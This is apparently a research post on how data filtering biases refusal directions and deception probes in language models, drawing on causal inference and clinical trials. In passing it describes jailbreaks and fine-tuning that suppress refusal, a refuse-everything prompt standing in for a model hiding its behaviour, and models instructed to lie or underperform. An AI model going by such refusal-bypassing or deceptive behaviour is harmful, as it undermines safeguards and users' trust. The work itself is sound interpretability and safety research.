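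**Recognising harm and refusing.** A model usually seems to recognise that a request is harmful and then refuse because of it. Jailbreaks, which are attacks that make models answer harmful requests, seem able to interrupt either step. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes made a model represent a harmful request as harmless. Other jailbreaks mainly suppressed the refusal signal, and in some cases the model still represented the request as harmful. Fine-tuning on 50 to 400 examples of compliance also made models accept new harmful requests while their representation of harm barely changed, so a model can recognise harm without refusing.

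A model can also refuse without recognising harm, for example when a request lacks necessary information or asks for something the model cannot do. Recognising harm is therefore not part of what refusal means in general, and I would classify it as a mediator.

The objection is that safety researchers usually use "refusal" more narrowly, to mean declining a request because it is harmful. In that sense, recognising harm would be part of refusal, and a model that declined without recognising any harm would only be malfunctioning.

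A later result from Joad and colleagues gives this objection some support. Their directions for different kinds of refusal steered models almost identically at the one strength in their main results, but had different effects at moderate strengths. With directions for safety and content policy, refusals rose steeply and levelled off early, while directions for missing capabilities and underspecified requests needed stronger steering. Refusing because of harm may therefore be partly distinct inside the model from refusing for other reasons, although the effects could also differ because some directions contain less of a shared refusal component.

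Recognition of harm may not be a single vector $m$ either. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. If the recognised harms are mostly about weapons in one set and insults in the other, balancing the sets on a yes-or-no $M$ would still leave part of the recognition in the direction.

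**Apologetic wording and refusing.** A model can refuse without apologising, or apologise for a delay and then answer. Apologetic wording therefore looks like an incidental effect of refusal.

However, each token that a model writes affects the next. Once a reply begins with "I cannot", a refusal is by far the most likely continuation. If refusal means the whole reply, its opening words help cause the rest. The way a study measures refusal can even make these words part of the definition. For example, Zhao and colleagues search for stock phrases, so their method doesn't count a refusal that lacks one.

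Even if a refusal's wording is incidental to the concept, a curator cannot safely control for it by dropping every reply that apologises. That would remove most refusals, and the few left might be unusual in other ways. Because refusal causes the apology, holding the apology fixed also removes much of the variation in refusal.

### One filter, both errors

Keeping only refused prompts combines overcontrol with selection bias. In the running example, it removes the refusal vector $w$ and gives alarming vocabulary a weight of −0.355, which ties such words to harmlessness. Both effects come from holding $B$ fixed, but they involve different arrows:

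$$C \to B \to h \qquad\text{and}\qquad C \to B \leftarrow N$$

Refusal mediates the effect of the harmful request on the activations in the first path, and is a collider in the second, where harm and vocabulary both affect it.

The curator could weight the refused harmless prompts so that those with an alarming word carry 61.3% of the weight, matching the share of such prompts in the refused harmful set. Vocabulary would then cancel out between the two sets, although the ten plainly worded harmless prompts would carry the other 38.7% of the weight. No weighting could recover the refusal vector, however, because the model refused every prompt in the data.

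The vocabulary component is the only one that is a mistake under every definition of the target. A curator who wants to separate harmfulness from refusal uses the filter to remove $w$, but if the goal is a vector that makes a model refuse, the filter removes the most direct means of doing so.

### A model that refuses everything

One experiment holds refusal fixed without dropping any prompts. Zhao and colleagues cite *COSMIC*, by Siu and colleagues, as finding that a direction computed from refused harmful and refused harmless prompts may be poor at causing refusal. They take this to support their view that the last template token mainly represents shallow refusal signals.

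To study a worst case in which a model hides its behaviour, Siu and colleagues used the refuse-everything system prompt mentioned earlier. They computed difference-in-means vectors from 180 harmful and 180 harmless training prompts at the last five template tokens of every layer. Since the replies no longer distinguished the two sets, they selected a vector by its effect on activations. A good candidate made the activations for harmless prompts resemble those for harmful ones when added, and did the reverse when removed.

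They compared two versions. One applied the system prompt only when choosing a vector, and the other also applied it when computing the vectors. They then tested the chosen vectors, without the system prompt, on 512 harmful and 512 harmless prompts.

The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused after adding the vector, and of harmful prompts answered after removing it. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary training prompts and the second is for training prompts under complete refusal. The baseline method moves activations to their average level on harmless training prompts instead of removing the component entirely.

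| Model | Refused, plain addition | Refused, baseline method | Answered, plain removal | Answered, baseline method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 → 38 | 30 → 30 | 83 → 78 | 78 → 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 → 95 | 98 → 96 | 63 → 84 | 84 → 43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63 → 1 | 63 → 1 | 89 → 17 | 57 → 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76 → 36 | 95 → 66 | 90 → 55 | 81 → 48 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 → 6 | 76 → 10 | 0 → 5 | 53 → 2 |
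| Gemma 2 9B | 100 → 83 | 98 → 46 | 46 → 38 | 78 → 11 |

Selection bias cannot explain the declines. Both versions use the same harmful and harmless prompts, so the vocabulary is the same. Keeping only refused prompts would have left an unusual group of harmless ones, but here the model refused ordinary requests because the system prompt told it to.

Overcontrol could explain these results. In the additive picture, a model that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones gives $u + w$, and a model that refuses both gives only $u$. How well $u$ works should then depend on how readily harmfulness alone leads a model to refuse. The results roughly fit this. Steering along Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction worked well on Llama 3 and much less well on Qwen2. In the table, the Llama models lose little of their induced refusal, while the Qwen models lose a lot. The two studies used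 different model versions and token positions, so the match is only suggestive.

Length cannot be the whole explanation for the weaker steering. Losing $w$ shortens the vector, and a shorter vector would steer less when added. But plain removal depends only on the vector's direction, and its success on Qwen2.5 72B fell from 89% to 17%.

Besides holding refusal fixed, the system prompt may have made $u$ weaker or harder to find at the template tokens, because a model instructed to refuse everything has less need to work out whether a request is harmful. The baseline method's average for harmless prompts also now comes from prompts that the model refused, so moving activations to that level could leave some refusal in place. This might be why plain removal improved on Llama 3.1 8B while the baseline method got much worse.

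The Llama results also limit what Zhao and colleagues can conclude. If the template tokens represented only refusal, two sets of refused prompts should not have differed there in any useful way. Yet the difference between them made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 95% of harmless prompts. Either those tokens also carry information about harm, or refusal varies in strength and the model refused the harmful prompts more firmly. In the second case, holding the yes-or-no outcome fixed would not remove $w$ completely.

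### Why a drop in accuracy does not settle the matter

Curators can check for a confound by balancing the data on a suspected feature and seeing whether a probe gets worse. Social scientists similarly control for a variable on a supposed causal path and check whether the effect disappears, but *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (2016) warns that this can give biased estimates. A drop in a probe's performance is also ambiguous, because the feature could be a confound or part of the concept itself.

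Suppose the activations for the 2,000 prompts reveal $M$ clearly, along with a weaker cue that indicates the right label 70% of the time, whatever the value of $M$. The best strategy is to follow $M$, which gives an accuracy of 85%. After balancing, $M$ no longer predicts the label, and the best accuracy is 70%, from following the weaker cue.

Now replace $M$ with a variable $Z$ that records whether a prompt came from a collection of short commands. Suppose 80% of the harmful prompts did and 10% of the harmless ones, and that the activations reveal this just as clearly. Accuracy again falls from 85% to 70%. In the first case balancing removed the model's judgment of harm, and in the second it removed a difference between sources. The structures are

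$$C \to M \to h \qquad\text{and}\qquad C \leftarrow Z \to h$$

Cinelli et al. explain that conditioning on the middle variable blocks the association in both. We cannot tell from the accuracies which way the first arrow points.

Timing sometimes separates the source from the model's judgment. A curator chooses the source before the model reads anything, so the judgment cannot have caused the source. When the curator also sets the label $C$, the judgment comes later and cannot have caused the label either. But if the label is a behaviour, such as refusing or lying, both the source and the judgment come before it, so timing alone no longer separates them.

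Accuracy can also fall because balancing left only 600 of the 2,000 prompts, and a probe trained on fewer and less typical examples may do worse regardless of what the curator removed. Stable accuracy, in turn, does not show that balancing left the direction unchanged. If $u$ already separates the sets almost perfectly, removing $m$ barely lowers the probe's accuracy, but the difference-in-means still changes from $u + 0.7m$ to $u$.

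Before balancing, researchers have to decide whether a model's judgment of harm is part of what they mean by "refusal". Causal experiments can test whether changing that judgment changes how often the model refuses, but they can't answer this question of definition. Grätz recommends that sociologists who control for several aspects of family background also report the estimates without those controls. If researchers likewise published a direction from both before and after balancing, readers with different definitions could see how much balancing removed.

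## Detecting and correcting selection effects

Publishing the direction computed before and after filtering is as useful as publishing it before and after balancing. But a curator can catch many selection effects before looking at any activations, by counting how many examples of each kind remain after filtering.

### Counting what survived

A keep-rate report gives the share of examples that passed the filter, broken down by class and incidental feature together. For the consistency filter in the running example, it looks like this:

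| | Alarming | Plain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Harmless | 70% | 99% | 84.5% |
| All | 82.5% | 79.5% | 81% |

Alarming and plain prompts survive at nearly the same rate overall, because the alarming word makes harmful prompts more likely to survive and harmless ones less likely. The problem is therefore visible only in the four inner cells, not in the totals. Applying the odds-ratio rule to those cells gives the factor of 2.24.

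To find features that nobody has listed, a curator can train a text classifier to predict which examples the filter dropped, then look at the words it relies on. Each class needs its own classifier, because opposite effects can cancel when the classes are pooled. In the running example, the presence of the alarming word predicts survival with an AUC of 0.75 among harmful prompts, and its absence predicts survival with an AUC of 0.78 among harmless ones, but the pooled AUC is 0.52. A feature that predicts survival in one class is not necessarily a problem, since it may change the keep rate by the same ratio in the other.

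Filtering can bias a comparison between two classes even when it keeps the same share of each. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated a survey experiment in which people read one of several articles about a possible nuclear strike and then answered a question about it. The original researchers had dropped everyone who answered wrong. In the repeat, similar shares of readers failed the question after two versions of the article, 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed after one version and 63.7% after the other. Aronow and colleagues add that comparing the groups on measured features can reveal a problem with dropping people but can't rule one out, because the groups may differ on something nobody measured.

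*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports how often models lied when told to, and these figures can serve as keep rates. Four sizes of Gemma 3 answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to give a false answer. When told to answer falsely, the 4-billion-parameter model did so on 79.8% of the questions from Natural Questions, 64.4% of those from TriviaQA and 33.7% of the multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Dropping the failed lies would have cut MMLU's share of the lie set from 33.2% to 18.9%. If the honest set had been left unfiltered, the multiple-choice format would then have entered the direction with a weight of −0.14.

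Kumar kept the failed lies to avoid this kind of bias. The rates are approximate, because a program counted an answer as false whenever it lacked the exact reference string. It counted one reply as a lie because the model had written "World War II" instead of "WWII".

### Comparing directions and testing on mismatched examples

A curator who still has the dropped examples can build the direction with and without them. In the running example, the two vectors are $u + 0.62w$ and $u + 0.199v + w$. With perpendicular vectors of equal length, their cosine similarity is 0.96, which looks reassuring. The difference between them is more informative:

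$$d_{\text{filtered}} - d_{\text{unfiltered}} = 0.199\,v + 0.38\,w$$

The difference between the filtered and unfiltered directions contains only what the filter added. If this vector gives higher scores to harmless prompts with an alarming word than to harmless prompts without one, vocabulary is part of the change. Refusal is also part of the change, so the cleanest comparison uses prompts that the model answered. Small datasets also need a baseline, since dropping any 760 prompts would move the direction a little. Repeatedly dropping random prompts, as many from each class as the filter dropped, shows how large a change to expect by chance.

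The most direct way to test a direction or probe is to use examples where the concept and the feature disagree, which here are harmful prompts that sound plain and harmless prompts that sound alarming. The test set must be unfiltered, because the filter removes 40% of the first group and 30% of the second.

Von Klinski and colleagues built tests of this kind for lie probes, including the formatting test described earlier. Another test makes the false answer more probable than the true one by including earlier questions with wrong answers in the prompt, along with a scoring rule that rewards them. A third gives the model a persona who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it to express that belief. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Apollo Research probe trained on instructed pairs reached an AUC of 0.399 on the probability test and 0.747 on the belief test. Did-You-Lie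 scored 1.000 and 0.993.

Passing such tests only rules out the features they cover. On Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie scored almost perfectly on all three tests, but its AUC was 0.171 when truthful and false answers both followed the same persona prompt, so it must respond to something the tests do not vary.

### The pressure tests of deception probes

Kumar kept the failed lies, so the data also contain examples in which the model was told to lie but told the truth. The probes, which read the last token of the response, separated honest from deceptive examples with an AUC of at least 0.998. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.998 on questions where the model had lied as instructed and 0.999 where it had told the truth anyway. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. The probes therefore seem to detect the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to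 lie that the model failed to carry out, rather than the false answer. A consistency filter would have removed the failed lies needed to show this.

Kumar then changed the style of the answers. The system prompt told the model to be honest or to give a false answer, and also to write like a pirate, a five-year-old or one of six other characters or registers. Averaged over the eight styles, the AUC fell to 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485 for the four models in order of size. In a follow-up on two of the models, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The table gives averages over the four styles used for testing.

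| Model | Standard probe, first experiment | Standard probe, follow-up | Probe trained on extra styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that the largest model's probe collapsed because its training data was narrow, and that varied training data fixes it. The middle column does not fit this well, because a probe trained on the same narrow data already reached 0.921 in the follow-up, so the extra styles account for only 0.06 of the improvement. Kumar attributes the discrepancy with the original result at 27 billion parameters to a different choice of layer, but does not explain the one at 4 billion, where the score for a robotic style went from 0.542 to 0.993. The evidence that varied styles help is good, but the size of the original failure is much less certain.

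A style test also measures something different from a test on mismatched examples. If a pirate voice added the same vector to honest and deceptive answers, every score would shift equally and the AUC would not change. A drop in AUC therefore means the new style changed whatever separated the two sets. Kumar suggests that the instructions to be honest or deceptive produced slightly different styles, that the probe used this difference, and that the style instruction then overwrote it.

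Kumar also tested whether the probes merely detect entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Kumar estimated entropy at the probe's layer using the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into token predictions, and then residualised the activations, removing the part that entropy predicts. Across four models and three datasets, the correlation between entropy and probe score never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and its sign varied. Residualising lowered AUC by at most 0.0038. Kumar writes that every AUC stayed at or above 0.985 after the removal, but the reported results include one of 0.9705. That probe's AUC was 0.9688 before the removal, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion that entropy is not the main signal.

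But as with balancing, a drop this small cannot show that entropy is absent from the direction. Suppose a probe separates two sets by 4.5 standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.9993, and an independent cue separates them by one standard deviation. The cue alone would have an AUC of 0.76, but removing it would lower the combined AUC by only about 0.0002.

### Dropping whole pairs

Many contrastive datasets consist of matched pairs, such as a harmful and a harmless request about the same subject. When one member of a pair fails the filter, the curator can drop the other as well. Any feature that both members share then stays exactly balanced, whichever pairs the filter removes.

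Suppose the 4,000 prompts form 2,000 pairs, half with an alarming word in both members and half with one in neither. If the two members pass or fail independently, a pair survives with the product of their keep probabilities:

- alarming pairs: $0.95 \times 0.70 = 0.665$, so 665 survive
- plain pairs: $0.60 \times 0.99 = 0.594$, so 594 survive

Alarming words now appear in 52.8% of the prompts in both sets, compared with 50% before. The weight on $v$ is exactly zero, and the direction is $u + w$. However, only 1,259 pairs remain, or 2,518 prompts instead of 3,240.

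The shift to 52.8% matters only if the model represents harmfulness differently in alarming and plain requests. If the harmfulness vectors are $u_1$ for alarming requests and $u_0$ for plain ones, dropping pairs gives $0.528\,u_1 + 0.472\,u_0$ instead of an equal mix. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments*, derive the same weighting for trials in which participants drop out. If dropout is unrelated to the outcome once the matching variables are fixed, the estimate averages over kinds of pair, weighting each by the product of its two members' chances of staying.

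The product of the two members' survival rates can differ greatly between kinds of pair. Suppose two kinds are equally common, and each member survives 90% of the time in one kind and 30% in the other. The first kind then makes up 90% of the remaining pairs. Von Klinski and colleagues require a question to succeed on all three models, which multiplies the rates again. With independent success rates of 90% and 60% per model, two equally common kinds of question would make up 77% and 23% of the remaining data.

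Bai and colleagues find limited support for the claim that dropping incomplete pairs protects a trial against bias from dropout. In data from an experiment on insurance for small businesses in Egypt, dropping these pairs instead of keeping them changed the estimated effects by 13.8% on average, although only 1.4% of the outcomes were missing. That average is large partly because several of the effects were tiny.

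Pairing does not protect against selection bias in features that differ within a pair. If the curator matches the pairs on topic but lets vocabulary vary freely, the weight on $v$ is 0.199, the same as without pairing, and the curator has discarded more data.

A strict rule for selecting pairs can also leave few or no examples. Kumar wanted questions that a model answers correctly when told to answer honestly and wrongly when told to underperform. Out of up to 2,000 questions per model, only one met both conditions for each of the two smaller models, and none did for the two larger ones. The paper lists the intermediate counts as unknown, so readers can't tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or didn't underperform when told to.

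### Weighting by the inverse of the keep probability

Instead of dropping more examples, a curator can weight the remaining ones. *Selection Bias*, a set of UC Davis teaching notes, weights each selected case by one divided by its probability of selection. An example that had a 60% chance of passing the filter counts about 1.67 times, to make up for similar examples that the filter removed.

| Prompt | Kept | Weight | Weighted count |
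|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | 950 | 1.05 | 1,000 |
| Harmful, plain | 600 | 1.67 | 1,000 |
| Harmless, alarming | 700 | 1.43 | 1,000 |
| Harmless, plain | 990 | 1.01 | 1,000 |

Vocabulary is balanced again, so the weight on $v$ falls to zero. Weighting the prompts unequally makes an average noisier, but only slightly here. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 3,102 for the 3,240 prompts.

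Reweighting the remaining prompts cannot restore the discarded behaviours. Every remaining prompt is still either harmful and refused or harmless and answered, so the direction is $u + w$ rather than the original $u + 0.62w$. According to UC Davis, every relevant kind of case must have some chance of selection, but harmful prompts that the model answered had none.

The curator must also have measured the feature being corrected for. Weights based on vocabulary don't correct for sentence length or politeness, except where these correlate with vocabulary. The curator also needs to know the keep probabilities, which requires recording the features of the dropped prompts before deleting them.

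Weighting becomes unstable when a group almost never survives the filter. If the curator keeps only refused prompts, harmless plain prompts have a 1% chance of surviving, so ten remain and each gets a weight of 100. Those ten carry half the total weight of the harmless set, and its 310 prompts have an effective size of about 39. If three of the ten are about medicine, those three give medicine 15% of the harmless set's weight. The ten are also probably unusual in some way, since the model refused them without the usual trigger, and weighting magnifies that difference. In a small dataset, this group may have no surviving prompts to weight.

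### Sampling the same prompt repeatedly

Because a language model can respond to a prompt many times, a curator can sample it until the model has both refused and answered, then compare the two replies. Both replies come from the same prompt, so its harm, vocabulary, length and every other property are identical, including properties the curator did not measure.

The prompts that qualify are unusual, however. If the model refuses a prompt with probability $r$ on each attempt, two attempts give different behaviours with probability $2r(1-r)$:

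| Prompt | $r$ | Both behaviours in two attempts | Kept out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | 0.95 | 9.5% | 95 |
| Harmful, plain | 0.60 | 48% | 480 |
| Harmless, alarming | 0.30 | 42% | 420 |
| Harmless, plain | 0.01 | 2% | 20 |

Of the 1,015 kept prompts, 89% are harmful but plain, or harmless but alarming. The model sometimes refuses these requests and sometimes complies, and its internal state during such a refusal may differ from its state during a confident one. Increasing the number of attempts to 25 per prompt would lower the share to 68%, but no number of attempts will produce a pair from a prompt that the model always treats the same way.

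The method also cannot find any contrast in the activations before the response, because they depend only on the prompt and so are the same for both replies. Only activations at the response tokens can differ, and these mix the decision to refuse with its wording, such as "I cannot" in one reply and "Sure" in the other.

With models that reason in writing, activations can also be compared between the prompt and the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* uses a second filter besides the one described earlier. It treats each chain of thought separately and keeps a prompt with its chain if the five answers sampled from that chain all refuse or all comply. One prompt can therefore contribute both chains that lead to refusal and chains that lead to compliance. A curator who used only such prompts could compare activations at the end of the reasoning, before the answer begins. The chains would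 still differ in wording, and one may contain an explicit statement that the model should refuse.

Sampling each prompt repeatedly also gives an estimate of the probability that it passes the filter. Weighting the kept examples by the inverse of this probability balances even unmeasured features, as long as every prompt sometimes passes. For activations recorded before the response, the weighted average approximates the average over all the prompts, which can be computed directly without filtering.

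### What a clinical trial would estimate

An instruction to lie is like a prescribed treatment, because the curator decides which examples get it but the model may not comply. Trials have two standard ways to handle patients who don't take their medicine. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone as assigned, and a per-protocol analysis includes only those who adhered. As *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* explains, the intention-to-treat result is the effect of offering the treatment, not of taking part in it.

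Keeping every instructed example is like intention-to-treat. Suppose an instruction to lie adds a vector $g$ to the activations and a false answer adds $\ell$, and that the honest set contains no false answers. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gave false answers to 59.2% of the questions, so the direction is

$$d_{\text{all}} = g + 0.592\,\ell$$

This is the average effect of the instruction. If the curator keeps only the examples that obeyed, as in a per-protocol analysis, and $m$ stands for the multiple-choice format, the direction becomes

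$$d_{\text{obeyed}} = g + \ell - 0.143\,m$$

plus any other feature that affected whether the model obeyed. Lying now has its full weight, but the two sets no longer contain the same questions. The analysis plan for a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise*, gives the same warning about patients. Those whom a per-protocol analysis excludes are not a random sample, so a gap between the two results may not reflect the difference between prescribing a treatment and receiving it.

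Selecting on compliance is not always harmful. Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Revisiting sample selection as a threat to internal validity*, show that selection influenced by the treatment need not bias an estimate. Much depends on whether something else affects both selection and the outcome. For lies, the risk of bias comes from features that affect both whether the model obeys the instruction to lie and its activations. Multiple-choice format is probably one such feature.

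Trial statisticians sometimes estimate the effect on people who comply by dividing the intention-to-treat result by the compliance rate. Here that gives $1.69g + \ell$, which overstates the instruction's contribution. The method assumes that a treatment does nothing to people who don't take it, and Aronow and colleagues doubt that this holds even for survey respondents who misread an article. For a language model the assumption almost certainly fails, because the instruction is part of the input whether or not the model obeys. Kumar's probes gave similar scores to obeyed and disobeyed instructions.

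The analogy with trials also fails here, because an instruction to lie appears in the model's activations, whereas a prescription by itself does not appear in a patient's blood test. Health officials may care about the effect of offering a treatment, since they can only offer it, but a researcher building a lie detector has little use for a vector that represents having been told to lie. The analogy fits the refusal example even less well, because nobody can randomly assign harmfulness to a request without turning it into a different request.

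Researchers who study models have one advantage, because a model can answer each question under both instructions. A patient receives only one treatment, so nobody knows whether that patient would have complied with the other. Aronow and colleagues could only calculate limits for the people who would have passed the check under every version of the article, and the limits were too wide to be useful. With deterministic sampling, researchers can see which questions the model answers in compliance with both instructions. Keeping only those questions is the same as dropping the whole pair whenever the model disobeys either instruction.

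The trial literature also supports screening people before they receive a treatment, which changes whom the results apply to but doesn't distort the comparison. A knowledge filter that applies equally to the honest and lying sets is this kind of screen.

### Choosing a method for three targets

Suppose a curator has run the model on all 4,000 prompts and recorded $C$, $N$ and $B$. The consistency filter would discard 760 of them: 50 harmful alarming and 400 harmful plain prompts that the model answered, and 300 harmless alarming and 10 harmless plain prompts that it refused. These are the most useful prompts in the dataset, because each can be paired with others that differ from it in only one recorded variable.

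| Target | Comparison | Direction in the additive picture | Where to read activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of the request | Same vocabulary and behaviour, opposite label | $u$ | Last token of the instruction |
| The model's decision to refuse | Same label and vocabulary, opposite behaviour | $w$ | After the instruction, or at the end of written reasoning |
| Apologetic wording | Two refusals of the same prompt, one with an apology | The wording vector | Tokens of the response |

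If the target is a property of the prompt, such as harmfulness, the curator should start with all 4,000 prompts, which give $u + 0.62w$. To remove $w$, the curator can read the activations where Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness dominates, or match each of the 760 prompts with one of the opposite label. For instance, the curator would pair each refused, alarming, harmless prompt with a refused, alarming, harmful one. Both sets then contain 350 alarming prompts and 310 refusals, so the difference between them is $u$.

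Matching on refusal selects on a collider, so an unrecorded feature that makes refusal more likely will tend to enter the matched direction with a negative sign, as vocabulary did among refused prompts. The unfiltered direction doesn't have this problem, so comparing the two is a good check. If they give similar results at the last token of the instruction, refusal and its hidden causes are probably not a large part of either direction.

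To isolate the model's decision, $w$, the curator can pair each of the same 760 prompts with one that has the same label and vocabulary but got the opposite behaviour. The effects of harm and alarming words then cancel, but unrecorded causes of refusal now enter with a positive sign because they help explain why the model refused one prompt and answered the other. Sampling a single prompt repeatedly removes these causes, but only for activations after the model has begun to write.

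Before that point, a model that samples its replies may have only a tendency to refuse, so the natural label is its refusal rate over many attempts rather than a single outcome. For lying, the matching comparison is between false and true answers to similar questions under the same instruction to lie, which cancels $g$ and leaves $\ell$. This comparison requires keeping the true answers, which most curators discard as failed lies.

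When studying the wording of a response, the curator can hold both the prompt and the behaviour fixed. For example, they can sample responses to a prompt until the model has refused once with an apology and once without, then compare the two refusals over the same number of tokens. If 40% of refusals apologise whatever the prompt, two samples will include one refusal of each kind for 43% of the harmful alarming prompts, 17% of the harmful plain ones, 4% of the harmless alarming ones and almost none of the rest. The result therefore describes apologies in refusals of openly harmful requests. To cover the other prompts, the curator could write both versions of each refusal, so that scripted text is equally common on both sides, and then test the direction on refusals that the model wrote itself.
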